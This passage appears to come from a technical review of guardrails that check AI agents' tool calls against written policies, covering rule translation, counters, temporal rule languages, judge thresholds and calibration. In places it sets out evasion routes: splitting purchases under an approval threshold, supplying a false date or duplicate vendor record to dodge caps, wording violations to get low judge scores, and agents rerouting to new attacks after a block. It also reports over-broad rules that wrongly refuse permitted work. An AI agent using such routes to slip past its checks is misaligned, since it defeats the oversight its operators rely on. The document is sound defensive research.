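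Most of the observable policies still lacked information needed to check them. Of these observable policies, 26.4% named every command, path or pattern that a check would need. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on facts about the current task, such as whether the user had given approval. The approved-vendor rule also can't be checked until someone connects it to the vendor list. These proportions come from software development and may differ in purchasing or medicine.

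### What a narrow rule leaves out

Requirements can change meaning when someone turns them into rules. Koch and Wellbrock describe two ways this could happen to the vendor rule. In the first, the agent reads an outdated vendor record and orders from a supplier that is no longer approved, because nothing checks the list when the order goes out. In the second, a coarse rule blocks every vendor outside the catalogue, including one needed for a legitimate emergency purchase that should have gone through an exception process.

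*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports an overly broad rule derived from a benchmark's airline customer-service policy. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocked every call to the flight-update tool for basic-economy bookings. But the same tool also changes the cabin, and another clause allows basic-economy passengers to upgrade. In a sample of 15 refusals under this rule, all blocked attempts to change only the cabin, and at least four of the refusals were clearly wrong. A hand-written reference rule contained the same mistake, so comparing the two could not reveal it.

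Duties are harder to translate than prohibitions, because a gate that stops actions cannot make an agent perform one. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system whose exported policy enforces duties stated with "must" only as permissions, so a duty to notify a supplier would become permission to do so. Datla and colleagues report that their pipeline can drop qualifiers and blur the distinction between "may", "should" and "shall". *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether coding agents follow a project's rules, avoids part of this problem by providing a checker for each of its 823 mandatory rules and none for its 166 "should" rules.

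A rule that accurately encodes a policy can also miss errors that matter to the user. *Think Before You Act* describes a gate that combines code with yes-or-no questions compiled from a policy. Of the 101 incorrect calls in its development data, 42 failed none of the questions, because the questions cover only the policy and not what the user asked for. An agent that orders the wrong laptops from an approved vendor for €4,000 makes the same kind of error.

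### Translation by language models

Writing checks by hand takes time. Earlier researchers wrote an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records but hand-coded only 23 of the rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a language model to translate the same policy into Cedar, the language that Amazon's gateway uses. A program checked the translation for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether it matched the original policy text.

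In a replay of recorded runs, the new rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. Many of the refusals may therefore have been correct, but the study did not independently determine which writes the policy permitted. It shows that the translation covers more of the policy, but not how accurate the translation is.

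*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) reports test results for access policies translated into Rego, another policy language. Of the policies the system accepted, 95.3% compiled. The code passed 82.2% of positive tests, which normally check that a permitted request succeeds, and 98.9% of negative tests, which normally check that a forbidden request fails. If the tests follow that convention, the code wrongly refused requests more often than it wrongly allowed them. The system generated the tests itself, so a misreading of the policy could affect both the code and its tests.

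*NOMOS* measures how often the rules are defective. A model reads each clause and proposes rules by choosing from a fixed list of conditions and the agent's available tools. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that win a majority vote. An ordinary program then checks each candidate for structural defects. In one case, a clause about authenticating the user became a rule that blocked all tools until authentication, including the only two that could perform it, so every conversation would have been stuck.

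The program repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline policy (37%) and 7 of 53 for a retail policy (13%). In a separate run without the compiler's checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger, more capable model made such errors less often, but 6 of its 91 candidates still referred to information that the tool does not receive.

The compiled rules worked well on the clauses that Yu and colleagues measured. The share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Although the airline agent made only a third as many such calls, the share of runs that completed the task without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, which suggests that the checks did not simply stop it from working. The measurements used separate hand-written rules covering 16 airline clauses and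 11 retail clauses, so they do not show compliance with the whole policy. The compiler found rules in only 6 of the 8 airline sections and 8 of the 12 retail sections. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 were of two clauses that the compiler had never encoded.

Structural checks do not detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. For example, the compiler turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had completed their task. Another method is back-translation, in which a model describes the finished rule in plain language for comparison with the source. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*,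 18 of the 31 remaining errors came from dropping a stated permission or duty, and back-translation found 17 of those 18.

A translated policy can agree with every recorded example and still be wrong. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) translated one airline policy five times and revised each version until it agreed with a model's judgement on every recorded decision. They then tested the versions on three new tasks. The hand-written policy and two of the translations succeeded in all 15 trials, while the worst translation succeeded in 10. Seven of the eight failures involved the same cancellation task. The main error was requiring every cancellation to have a reason covered by travel insurance, although the policy allows insurance as only one of several grounds. The recorded examples contained three cancellation attempts, all of them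 violations, so checking against them could not show that the rule was too strict. The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model, so both could misread the policy in the same way.

Feedback from actual failures helps models translate rules. Zheng and colleagues had a model translate 38 project rules and tested the results on 114 recorded violations. The first versions detected 77.2% of the violations. After the model saw the cases it had missed and revised its rules once, detection rose to 94.7%. The improvement on new cases could be smaller, because the second test reused the violations that had prompted the revision. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 false alarms in the first test, so anyone revising a rule to catch more violations should also retest it on permitted actions.

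## Rules that give an exact answer

A program that checks whether a €6,200 purchase exceeds €5,000 returns the same answer every time. Neither the agent's justification for the purchase nor any wording in a web page or an email can change it. Computer scientists call rules that can be checked this way deterministic. These rules range from a test on one argument of a tool call to a condition on everything the agent has done so far.

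### Why a limit on single orders needs a counter

*RATION* (2026), which describes access control for agents, distinguishes a per-action limit from a total limit. A per-action limit is the largest value an argument may have in one call. A total limit restricts the number of calls or their combined value. The procurement company's €5,000 threshold applies to each order, and its €20,000 cap is a total limit.

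The €5,000 test checks only the current call, so an agent can avoid the approval requirement by splitting a purchase. For example, an agent that needs €24,000 worth of laptops from one vendor could place five orders of €4,800, and all five would pass.

The cap needs a counter. Let spent(*k*, *w*) be the amount the company has already ordered from vendor *k* on day *w*. When the agent proposes an order of *v* euros, the gate tests whether

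spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ 20,000

and adds *v* to the counter if the order goes ahead. Ray uses the same test for a daily cap on transfers and takes the day from a trusted clock. Each new day starts a new counter at zero, so nothing has to reset the old one.

| Order | Amount | Spent before | Spent + amount | €5,000 test | €20,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4,800 | €0 | €4,800 | Pass | Pass |
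| 2 | €4,800 | €4,800 | €9,600 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | €4,800 | €9,600 | €14,400 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | €4,800 | €14,400 | €19,200 | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | €4,800 | €19,200 | €24,000 | Pass | Block |

The cap stops the fifth order, but by then the company has spent €19,200 without a manager's approval. If the approval rule used the same daily total, the second order would go to a manager. Managers would also have more orders to approve, since two unrelated orders of €3,000 would trigger the rule. An agent could still avoid both counters by spreading the laptops over several vendors or days. Catching that would require further totals, such as by product or by month. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) tests this kind of evasion with a prompt that directs an agent to break a large violation into small, harmless-looking steps.

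The counter must include only orders that go ahead. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a suitable method. The monitor suspends the call, works out what the state would be if the call ran, and checks that state against the policy. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor discards the update. In the example, the blocked fifth order leaves the total at €19,200, so a later order for €800 can still pass.

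Simultaneous orders can exceed a cap if the gate checks them all before updating its counter. If two orders of €4,800 arrive when the total is €14,400, each appears to bring the total to €19,200, but together they bring it to €24,000. *LEANGUARD* records a reservation for each admitted call before the tool runs, so the next check includes it. If the tool never reports whether the call succeeded, the reservation stays and continues to count toward the quota. The gate may then block an order that was within the cap, but it will not allow one that exceeds it.

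### Three ways to write a rule about the past

A counter reduces the history to one number, but other rules depend on which events occurred and in what order. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that any irreversible action on an object requires an earlier approval for that object, so a manager's approval for office chairs must not release an order for laptops. *Sapien* (2026) instead describes whole sequences of permitted calls, and allows a call only if the history plus that call could be the beginning of one of those sequences.

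The languages of AgentSpec, Agent-C and LeanGuard differ in how much of this is built in. The table shows the company's approval rule in the style of each.

| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above €5,000 | When the agent creates an order, if the amount is above €5,000, ask the user | *Before* an order above €5,000, an approval call for the same order must have succeeded | An order above €5,000 requires that *once* in the past a manager approved this exact order |
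| A call that no rule mentions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| After a violation | Stop, ask the user, run another action, or have the model re-examine its plan | Discard the call and have the model generate another | Refuse, with or without an explanation |
| Proof | None | Written proof about the algorithm | Computer-checked proof about the program that decides |

AgentSpec rules consist of a trigger, a condition and a response, and can apply before an action, after the action returns a result, or when the agent finishes its task. According to Wang and colleagues, a condition is a function that receives the user's instruction and the trajectory so far. A developer can therefore write a condition that keeps a count or looks for an earlier approval, but has to code it by hand.

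*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose language has built-in constraints on the order of tool calls. *Before* requires an earlier call, *After* requires a later one, and *Seq* requires two calls in sequence. *Forall* sets a condition on every call to a tool, and *Exists* requires at least one call that meets a condition. The conditions can refer to arguments, to the results of earlier calls and to data stored in the tools. In one retail example, an agent may open an order's details only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer.

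Agent-C translates the rules and the history into a logical formula. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, to check if any continuation of the run could still satisfy every rule. If none could, Agent-C discards the proposed call. The check runs while the model is still writing. With a model whose weights are public, Agent-C can delete the call and resume from that point. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again.

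LeanGuard's rules look only backwards. *Previous* refers to the last relevant event, *once* to any earlier event, and *since* to a condition that has held continuously from some event onwards, such as an approval that nobody has revoked since the manager gave it. A developer can restrict each of these to a time window or to events about one customer or order. LeanGuard admits a call when

(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check fails with an error).

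The last part makes LeanGuard fail-closed. Suppose a rule requires that nobody has revoked the approval, and the file of revocations fails to load. A simple program might find no revocation and let the order through, but LeanGuard refuses the order.

Both Agent-C and LeanGuard come with a proof that an admitted call satisfies the rules. Kamath and colleagues prove this for Agent-C's algorithm as written in the paper, so a mistake in the code could go unnoticed. *LEANGUARD* writes both the policies and the program that evaluates them in Lean, and proves that for every possible history the program's answer matches a separate mathematical definition of the rule language. A computer checks that proof each time someone builds the policy, so a programming mistake in the evaluator would make the proof fail.

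### What the evaluations measured

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec with hand-written rules in three settings. The first used 750 risky instructions for an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Acting as the user, the researchers reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run because they could do no harm. Most of the 89 unflagged programs belonged to two categories in which the agent had not written the flaw the instruction asked for.

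The second setting used 250 hazardous tasks for a robot, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the tasks for a given type of hazard, and with rules it completed none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the third setting, a self-driving system with rules obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken it. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of these same risks. The results show that AgentSpec can express such rules, but they don't show how well its users would anticipate risks that nobody had described to them.

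Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and they added 17 adversarial cases to each set. In one of these cases, a customer demands a refund to an account other than the one used to pay. They tested three sizes of the open model Qwen3, plus Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks in which the agent followed the policy.

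| Model | Domain | No guardrail | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 79.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | Not tested | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | Not tested | 100% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | Not tested | 100% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | Not tested | 100% |

Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the adversarial retail cases and GPT-5 in 4%, while no model did so with Agent-C. Newer models may break the policy less often, but Agent-C's 100% compliance should hold for them too, because it releases only calls that satisfy its rules.

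The comparison with AgentSpec is less conclusive because Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems. They note that AgentSpec cannot refer to data stored in the tools, which may explain part of the gap. But AgentSpec also sometimes let agents act before authenticating the customer. Its conditions can inspect earlier calls, so that failure could come from how the team wrote the rules rather than from the language.

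Agent-C was also slower, averaging 480 seconds on ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 without a guardrail. These times cover the whole task, including any replacement calls the model has to write, so they are a poor measure of the rule check's speed.

*LEANGUARD* used a later version of the benchmark, with 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. It tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each with no guardrail, with a guardrail that refused calls without explanation, and with one that explained its refusals. The three policies contain 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Without the guardrail, at least 33 forbidden calls changed stored data. The true number may be higher, because the recordings do not show whether the customer had consented. Of the 33 calls, 17 broke a rule about the order of steps, for example by acting on a phone line before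 identifying the customer. With LeanGuard, which stopped 1,702 calls, no forbidden calls changed stored data.

The 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 episodes, or 2%. Most forbidden calls in the unguarded runs changed nothing, so the number of calls a guardrail blocks greatly overstates the harm it prevents. The team also scored two other guardrails against the Lean rules. Forbidden calls took effect in 1.6% of episodes with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent, neither significantly different from the 2% without a guardrail. LeanGuard had an advantage in this comparison because its own rules determined what counted as a violation.

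On a separate benchmark called DTap, LeanGuard greatly reduced successful prompt injections, but agents' success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% because they could read data but not change it. Telecom was the exception, because its legitimate tasks rarely required changes. Task success stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A company whose agents have to place orders would need rules that allow some changes, and the DTap results do not show how many attacks would then succeed.

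### What an explanation changes

When LeanGuard refuses a call, it can tell the agent which rule the call broke and give a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. Across the five models, adding these explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents repeated the same call after 22% of refusals, down from 30% without explanations.

Agents also corrected themselves more often. *LEANGUARD* counts a recovery when an agent meets the missing requirement and then executes the action it first proposed. Recoveries rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of refused actions. The share is still small, partly because many refusals have no remedy. In 344 of 1,613 cases, the agent had already performed the action or the policy did not allow it.

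A program can sometimes find the correction without the model. LeanGuard's repair tool tries small edits that a policy author has marked as consistent with the user's intent, and returns one only with a proof that the policy allows it. For example, if an agent has a budget of 100 units, 60 of them already spent, and proposes to spend 70 more, the tool can suggest 40, provided the task permits a smaller amount. On recorded refusals, it found a permitted edit for 88 of the 252 calls with wrong argument values, typically within 2 milliseconds. The team ran it only after the episodes had ended, so it is unknown whether agents would benefit from the suggestions.

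### Policies that a gate can and cannot enforce

Ray proves that a gate can enforce a policy only if every violation occurs at a definite step, after which nothing the agent does can make the history acceptable again. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property. The vendor cap is a safety property because it is violated by the order that takes the total above €20,000. A ban on sending messages after the user has revoked access is another example.

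The proof requires the gate to be sound and transparent. A sound gate never lets through actions that break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. A transparent gate never blocks or changes anything when the agent's proposals all comply. For a safety property, the gate can meet both requirements by tracking the history and refusing exactly those actions that would complete a violation. To do this, it needs a program that can recognise which histories are still acceptable, and exact answers to every condition in the rule, so judges that can make mistakes need a different analysis.

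"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because no delay, however long, violates it. If the agent pays a supplier on Monday and no confirmation has arrived by Friday, one could still arrive on Saturday, and the same is true after any number of further days. Yet the gate has to decide on Monday whether to allow the payment. Allowing it makes the gate unsound, because the confirmation may never come and the gate cannot take the money back. Blocking it makes the gate no longer transparent, because the supplier might have confirmed the payment.

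The monitors in *More Enforceable Security Policies* can enforce this policy by holding the payment until a confirmation appears and then releasing both. Ray's gate must decide on each action immediately, so it cannot do this. In practice, holding the payment would often fail because a supplier usually confirms a payment only after receiving it. Ray also shows that letting the gate replace one action with another does not enable it to enforce any more policies.

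A company can often rewrite such a policy so that a gate can enforce it. For example, it can require the supplier to confirm the invoice before the payment, which is an ordinary rule about order. Another method requires the duty to be met before the task ends. *MENTOR* (2026) treats finishing as a tool call named "done" and can require certain actions before it. An agent that calls "done" with a payment unconfirmed breaks the rule at a definite step, so the gate can refuse the call, though it cannot make the supplier confirm. Agent-C similarly checks *After* constraints when the model tries to end the run. If a required call is still missing, the run ends with an error, but the payment has already gone out.

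If the rule requires confirmation within 24 hours, a violation is clear once the deadline passes, but the gate cannot prevent it because there is no action to block. The company could instead forbid new payments to any supplier whose confirmation is overdue, which limits the loss to the payments already made.

### Whether a rule can ever fire

A company with dozens of rules would want to check in advance that each one can block something. A rule against orders that are both above €5,000 and below €500 never fires, and someone who meant "or" would want a warning. The contradiction is easy to spot here, but it can be hard to see in a rule that depends on a long history.

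Ray proves that in a sufficiently rich rule language, no program can determine for every set of rules whether those rules could ever block an action. Two counters are enough if the rules can increase them, decrease them and test whether they are zero. Such rules can imitate any computer program, executing one instruction each time the agent acts. An author can write them to block an action if and only if the imitated program halts. A checker that worked for every set of rules could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

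These rules remain easy to enforce because the gate only has to carry out the next instruction. *VIGIL* (2026) relies on a similar difference. A solver can decide a safety rule over a finite recorded history, because the rule expands into a formula it can handle, but it cannot directly decide arbitrary rules about endless runs.

Caps and revocations avoid the problem because they use much weaker counters. In the language Ray analyses, a counter can only go up, and a rule can compare it only with a fixed number. This makes a complete check possible for two reasons. First, a vendor's exact total no longer matters once it has passed the cap. If the company counts in whole euros, the checker has to consider only the totals from 0 to 20,000 and one value for "over the cap", or 20,002 values in all. Second, the vendors' totals do not affect each other. If any series of orders can break the cap,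 a series of orders to one vendor can, so the checker has to follow only one vendor even if the company has thousands. A revocation is simpler still because it needs only a yes-or-no flag.

The check always finishes, and its memory use grows moderately with the size of the rule set, but in the worst case it could take a very long time. The same method covers rules that require authentication before access and quotas on the number of calls.

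Small extensions can remove the guarantee. If a company subtracts cancelled orders from the day's total, that counter can go down, and Ray's method does not cover counters that go down. Keeping cancellations in a separate total and comparing the two doesn't help, because comparing counters can have the same effect as letting them go down. Many such policies can still be analysed, but no general checker is guaranteed to give an answer for all of them.

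### Wrong rules and false data

LeanGuard's proof cannot detect a missing rule. A language model judge reported policy violations in 88 episodes in which LeanGuard had explained its refusals, even though every executed call satisfied the Lean rules. Some of these reports were wrong because the judge lacked facts that LeanGuard had checked, but others identified real gaps in the rules. For example, the telecom policy limits how much extra mobile data a customer may buy in total, but the Lean version had no rule for this limit. The agent could exceed it through a series of purchases that each passed every check, much as the procurement agent can split an order.

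A rule can also be wrong, and the gate would still apply it exactly as written. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write AgentSpec rules, and these stopped 87% of the risky code but prevented law-breaking in only five of the eight driving scenarios. One rule imposed the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. Another, meant to stop a robot from spilling liquids on the wrong things, banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

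Rules that are each correct can produce a bad result together. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, checks the size of each payment and then whether it would exceed any running limit. When an agent has several policies, the protocol allows a payment if any one of them permits it. A generous policy for emergencies would therefore override a strict one for daily purchases, unless the emergency policy's author had limited it to real emergencies.

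False data has the same effect as a wrong rule. In the *LEANGUARD* experiments, a language model produced the record of what the customer had confirmed, and at least one record omitted the customer's limit on the payment. The gate found that the call matched the record. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data during a run. In the procurement company, an employee who orders by telephone would break that assumption, because the ledger would show too little spending until someone entered the order. An agent that could supply its own date could open a new counter by giving tomorrow's date. A vendor with two entries in the company's records would have two counters, so the agent could spend €40,000 there in a day without breaking the cap on either.

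## Uncertain judgements and risk thresholds

Only one of the procurement company's five rules, the ban on sending personal data to outsiders, needs a judge. A program can search an email for phone numbers, but it would miss "our colleague in accounts who has been off since her operation", which identifies one person in a small office and reveals something about her health. The company has to decide how likely the judge must rate a violation before the gate blocks the email.

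### Scores and error rates

In Ray's experiments, most judges are language models that read a proposed action and return a whole number from 0 (clearly compliant) to 100 (clearly a violation). Dividing by 100 gives a score *s* between 0 and 1. The gate blocks the action if *s* ≥ *θ*, where *θ* is the risk threshold. Two error rates describe the result:

- **False-block rate, α:** the probability that the gate blocks an action that the policy permits.
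- **Miss rate, β:** the probability that the gate allows an action that violates the policy.

Measuring them requires examples that someone has already labelled. Suppose the company labels 100 old emails, finds that 20 of them break the rule, and gets these results from its judge:

| Threshold *θ* | Violations missed | β | Permitted emails blocked | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 2 of 80 | 2.5% |
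| 0.5 | 4 of 20 | 20% | 6 of 80 | 7.5% |
| 0.2 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 24 of 80 | 30% |

Lowering the threshold can only add blocks. Some of the added blocks stop violations and others stop permitted emails, so the miss rate β falls while the false-block rate α rises. Statisticians plot the possible pairs of error rates as a "ROC curve". For a single decision, Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that each miss rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate. No combination of judges or extra layer of software can lower that rate further without new information about the action. The best point on the curve depends on how much a miss and a false block would each harm the company.

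When violations are rare, most blocks are mistakes even if the judge is good. Suppose 2% of 1,000 emails break the rule, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of permitted emails (α) and misses 10% of violations (β). The gate then blocks 18 of the 20 violations and 49 of the 980 permitted emails. Almost three quarters of its 67 blocks are wrong, so employees may stop taking them seriously.

### Several thresholds, several judges

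A gate can escalate actions that receive middling scores. For example, the company could let emails scoring below 0.2 go out, block those above 0.8 and send the rest to an employee. Yang's AgentTrust consults a language model only when its fixed rules do not settle a case, and then keeps the more severe of the two assessments. If AgentTrust cannot reach the model, it sends the action to review.

The gate in *Think Before You Act* acts only on confident answers. Its judge estimates the probability that the answer to a policy question, such as whether the customer confirmed a change, is yes. The gate counts the answer as no only when that probability is at most 5%, which reduces false blocks but misses more violations. It can return a flagged call to the agent twice, with an explanation each time, before letting the third attempt through unchecked. This keeps a false block from trapping the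 agent, but also lets a persistent violation through. On airline customer-service tasks, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for four of six agents and fell for two.

Adding a second judge shifts the balance between the two errors. Suppose two judges each have α = 5% and β = 10%, and the gate blocks an action if either judge flags it. If their errors are independent, the gate misses 1% of violations and blocks 9.75% of permitted actions. If they make exactly the same errors, the second judge changes nothing. Ray gives the general limits for any pattern of errors, which here are 0% to 10% for misses and 5% to 10% for false blocks. Two judges built on the same model may well make similar errors, so a company should measure the pair's combined error rates instead of multiplying the individual rates.

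### How misses add up over an episode

An agent that takes many steps gives the judge many chances to miss something. Let *q* be the share of proposed actions that violate the policy. A violation takes effect at a given step with probability *q*β, because the agent has to propose it and the judge has to miss it. The step is free of violations with probability 1 − *q*β. If the *H* steps of an episode are independent, all of them are free of violations with probability (1 − *q*β)^*H*, so the probability of at least one violation is

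*R* = 1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*.

With *q* = 0.02, β = 0.1 and *H* = 50, *R* is about 9.5%. A judge that catches nine out of ten violations therefore still misses at least one in almost 10% of episodes. The table keeps *q* at 0.02 and varies β and *H*.

| Miss rate β | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no guardrail) | 18.3% | 63.6% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 33.0% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

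To keep the risk of a 50-step episode at 1%, the company needs a judge with β of about 0.01. It could get the same result with the weaker judge by using an agent that proposes a tenth as many violations, because the risk depends only on the product *q*β. False blocks also add up, averaging between two and three per 50-step episode at α = 5%.

Real errors are often not independent. A judge that doesn't recognise payslips as personal data will miss all twenty payslips that an agent sends in one afternoon. When errors cluster like this, violations affect fewer episodes than the formula predicts for the same average miss rate, but each affected episode contains more of them. Even without independence, *R* cannot exceed *H* × *q* × β, which is 10% in the example. Both calculations need values of *q* and β measured while the guardrail is running.

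### Setting a threshold from past violations

The company's table suggests that a threshold of 0.2 misses 5% of violations, but this estimate rests on a single missed email out of 20. Conformal calibration is a statistical method that turns a limited number of labelled violations into a threshold with a stated guarantee. Ray's version works as follows:

1. Collect *n* actions that violated the policy, and have the judge score them.
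2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, τ.
3. Calculate (*n* + 1) × τ and round down to a whole number *k*.
4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold. If *k* is 0, block everything.

Suppose the company has 19 violations and accepts a miss rate of 10%. Then *k* is 2, and the threshold is the second-lowest of the 19 scores. If the next violation resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The gate misses it only if its score is one of the lowest two, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%.

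This argument depends only on the order of the scores, so a score of 0.9 doesn't have to mean that 90% of such emails break the rule. That is useful because, as *Think Before You Act* warns, nothing guarantees that a judge's probabilities match real frequencies.

The method needs enough example violations to set a usable threshold. With 18 examples and a target miss rate of 5%, *k* is 0. Even a threshold at the lowest observed score would leave a 1 in 19 (5.3%) chance of a miss, so the gate can meet the target only by blocking everything, which makes the agent useless.

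Guarantees for whole episodes need far more data. Ray divides the acceptable risk per episode by the number of steps, so a 1% target over 50 steps allows a miss rate of only 0.02% per violating action. By the formula above, the company would need at least 4,999 labelled violations. The target is much stricter than the β of 0.01 calculated earlier because the proof holds even when violations are common. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids dividing by the number of steps, so 99 episodes can be enough for a 1% target, but future episodes have to resemble the recorded ones from beginning to end.

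Conformal calibration always depends on an assumption of this kind, which statisticians call exchangeability. If all the company's recorded violations were pasted customer lists, the guarantee does not cover job applicants' CVs that the agent starts forwarding to a recruitment firm. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the company might have collected, so a company whose sample happened to contain easily detected violations could have a miss rate above the guaranteed one. Calibration on ordinary data does not hold against an attacker, who can word a violation so that the judge gives it a low score.

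### Calibrating 23 judges

Ray tested the method on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter injected instructions. Ordinary user tasks made up 97 of the 132, and attack goals made up the other 35. Twenty-three judges scored all of them. Ray then split the instructions in half 500 times, each time using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it.

With a target miss rate of 5%, every judge had to block every instruction. The method needs at least 19 violations for this target, but half of the 35 violations is only 17 or 18, so the result reflects the sample size, not the quality of the judges. With a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted instructions. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but because there were so few examples, the true rate could have been as high as 26.4%, above the target.

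These numbers do not apply to calibration in general. On a separate set of 60 tool calls that Ray selected and labelled, again with a 10% target, the false-block rate was 58% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 3% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The smallest version, with half a billion parameters, had to block every call.

The AgentDojo instructions were also hard to judge because they came without context. A request to pay an invoice is legitimate if the user made it but may be an attack if it came from a web page. Ray tested this difference with 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same tool call and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from an untrusted tool output in the other. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 and tied in the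 other 108, and the smallest model tied every time. A judge therefore needs information about where an instruction came from and must be capable enough to use it.

### When a block changes the next proposal

Scoring a fixed list of actions doesn't show what the agent does after a refusal, so Ray ran a complete agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions. The agent used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the judges were that same model and its 3-billion-parameter version.

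| | No gate | 3-billion judge, *θ* = 0.5 | 7-billion judge, *θ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The weaker judge prevented more attacks because, at its threshold, it stopped most of what the agent tried to do. This drawback is clearest in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. There it blocked 85% of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The reduction with the 7-billion-parameter judge was so small that it could be due to chance. All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

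Ray repeated the three groups of tasks in which attacks could succeed and compared the same 389 cases with and without a gate. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes this as evidence that blocking an agent can lead it to take a different path that ends in another attack. Some of these differences may be random variation, since 45 attacks succeeded against the unguarded agent in the first run of these cases and 38 in the second.

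A mathematical argument supports the same conclusion without using those counts. In this argument, two agents each propose an email with a 50% chance of containing personal data. If the email goes out, both agents follow it with a harmless one. If the gate blocks it, the first agent proposes a harmless email, while the second rewrites the original and again has a 50% chance of including personal data. The judge gives every email the same score, so the gate can't distinguish between them.

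Without a guardrail, the two agents produce identical logs. To rule out every violation, the gate has to block the first email from either agent, which is a false block half the time. For the second agent, it also has to block the rewritten email, which raises the expected number of false blocks from 0.5 to 1 per episode. The company can't tell which agent it has from the unguarded logs or by running the gate in log-only mode. It has to run the agent with the gate blocking emails.

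A gate can also use the score of a blocked attempt to judge the next one. In another of Ray's calculations, the agent tries again after each first block, and every second attempt gets the same low score. The second attempt violates the policy in 60% of cases if the first had a high score, and in 2% if the first had a low one. Among gates that keep the share of unsafe episodes to 5%, the best gate that uses the first score makes 0.55 false blocks per episode, compared with 1.14 for the best gate that applies one fixed threshold to each attempt.

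### Stronger judges in 2026

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a more capable judge, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that approves or blocks the actions of the company's widely used coding agent. In auto mode, routine actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the judge. The judge checks all other actions in up to two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length about the actions that the first flagged, and the judge blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

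| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real actions that went too far | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

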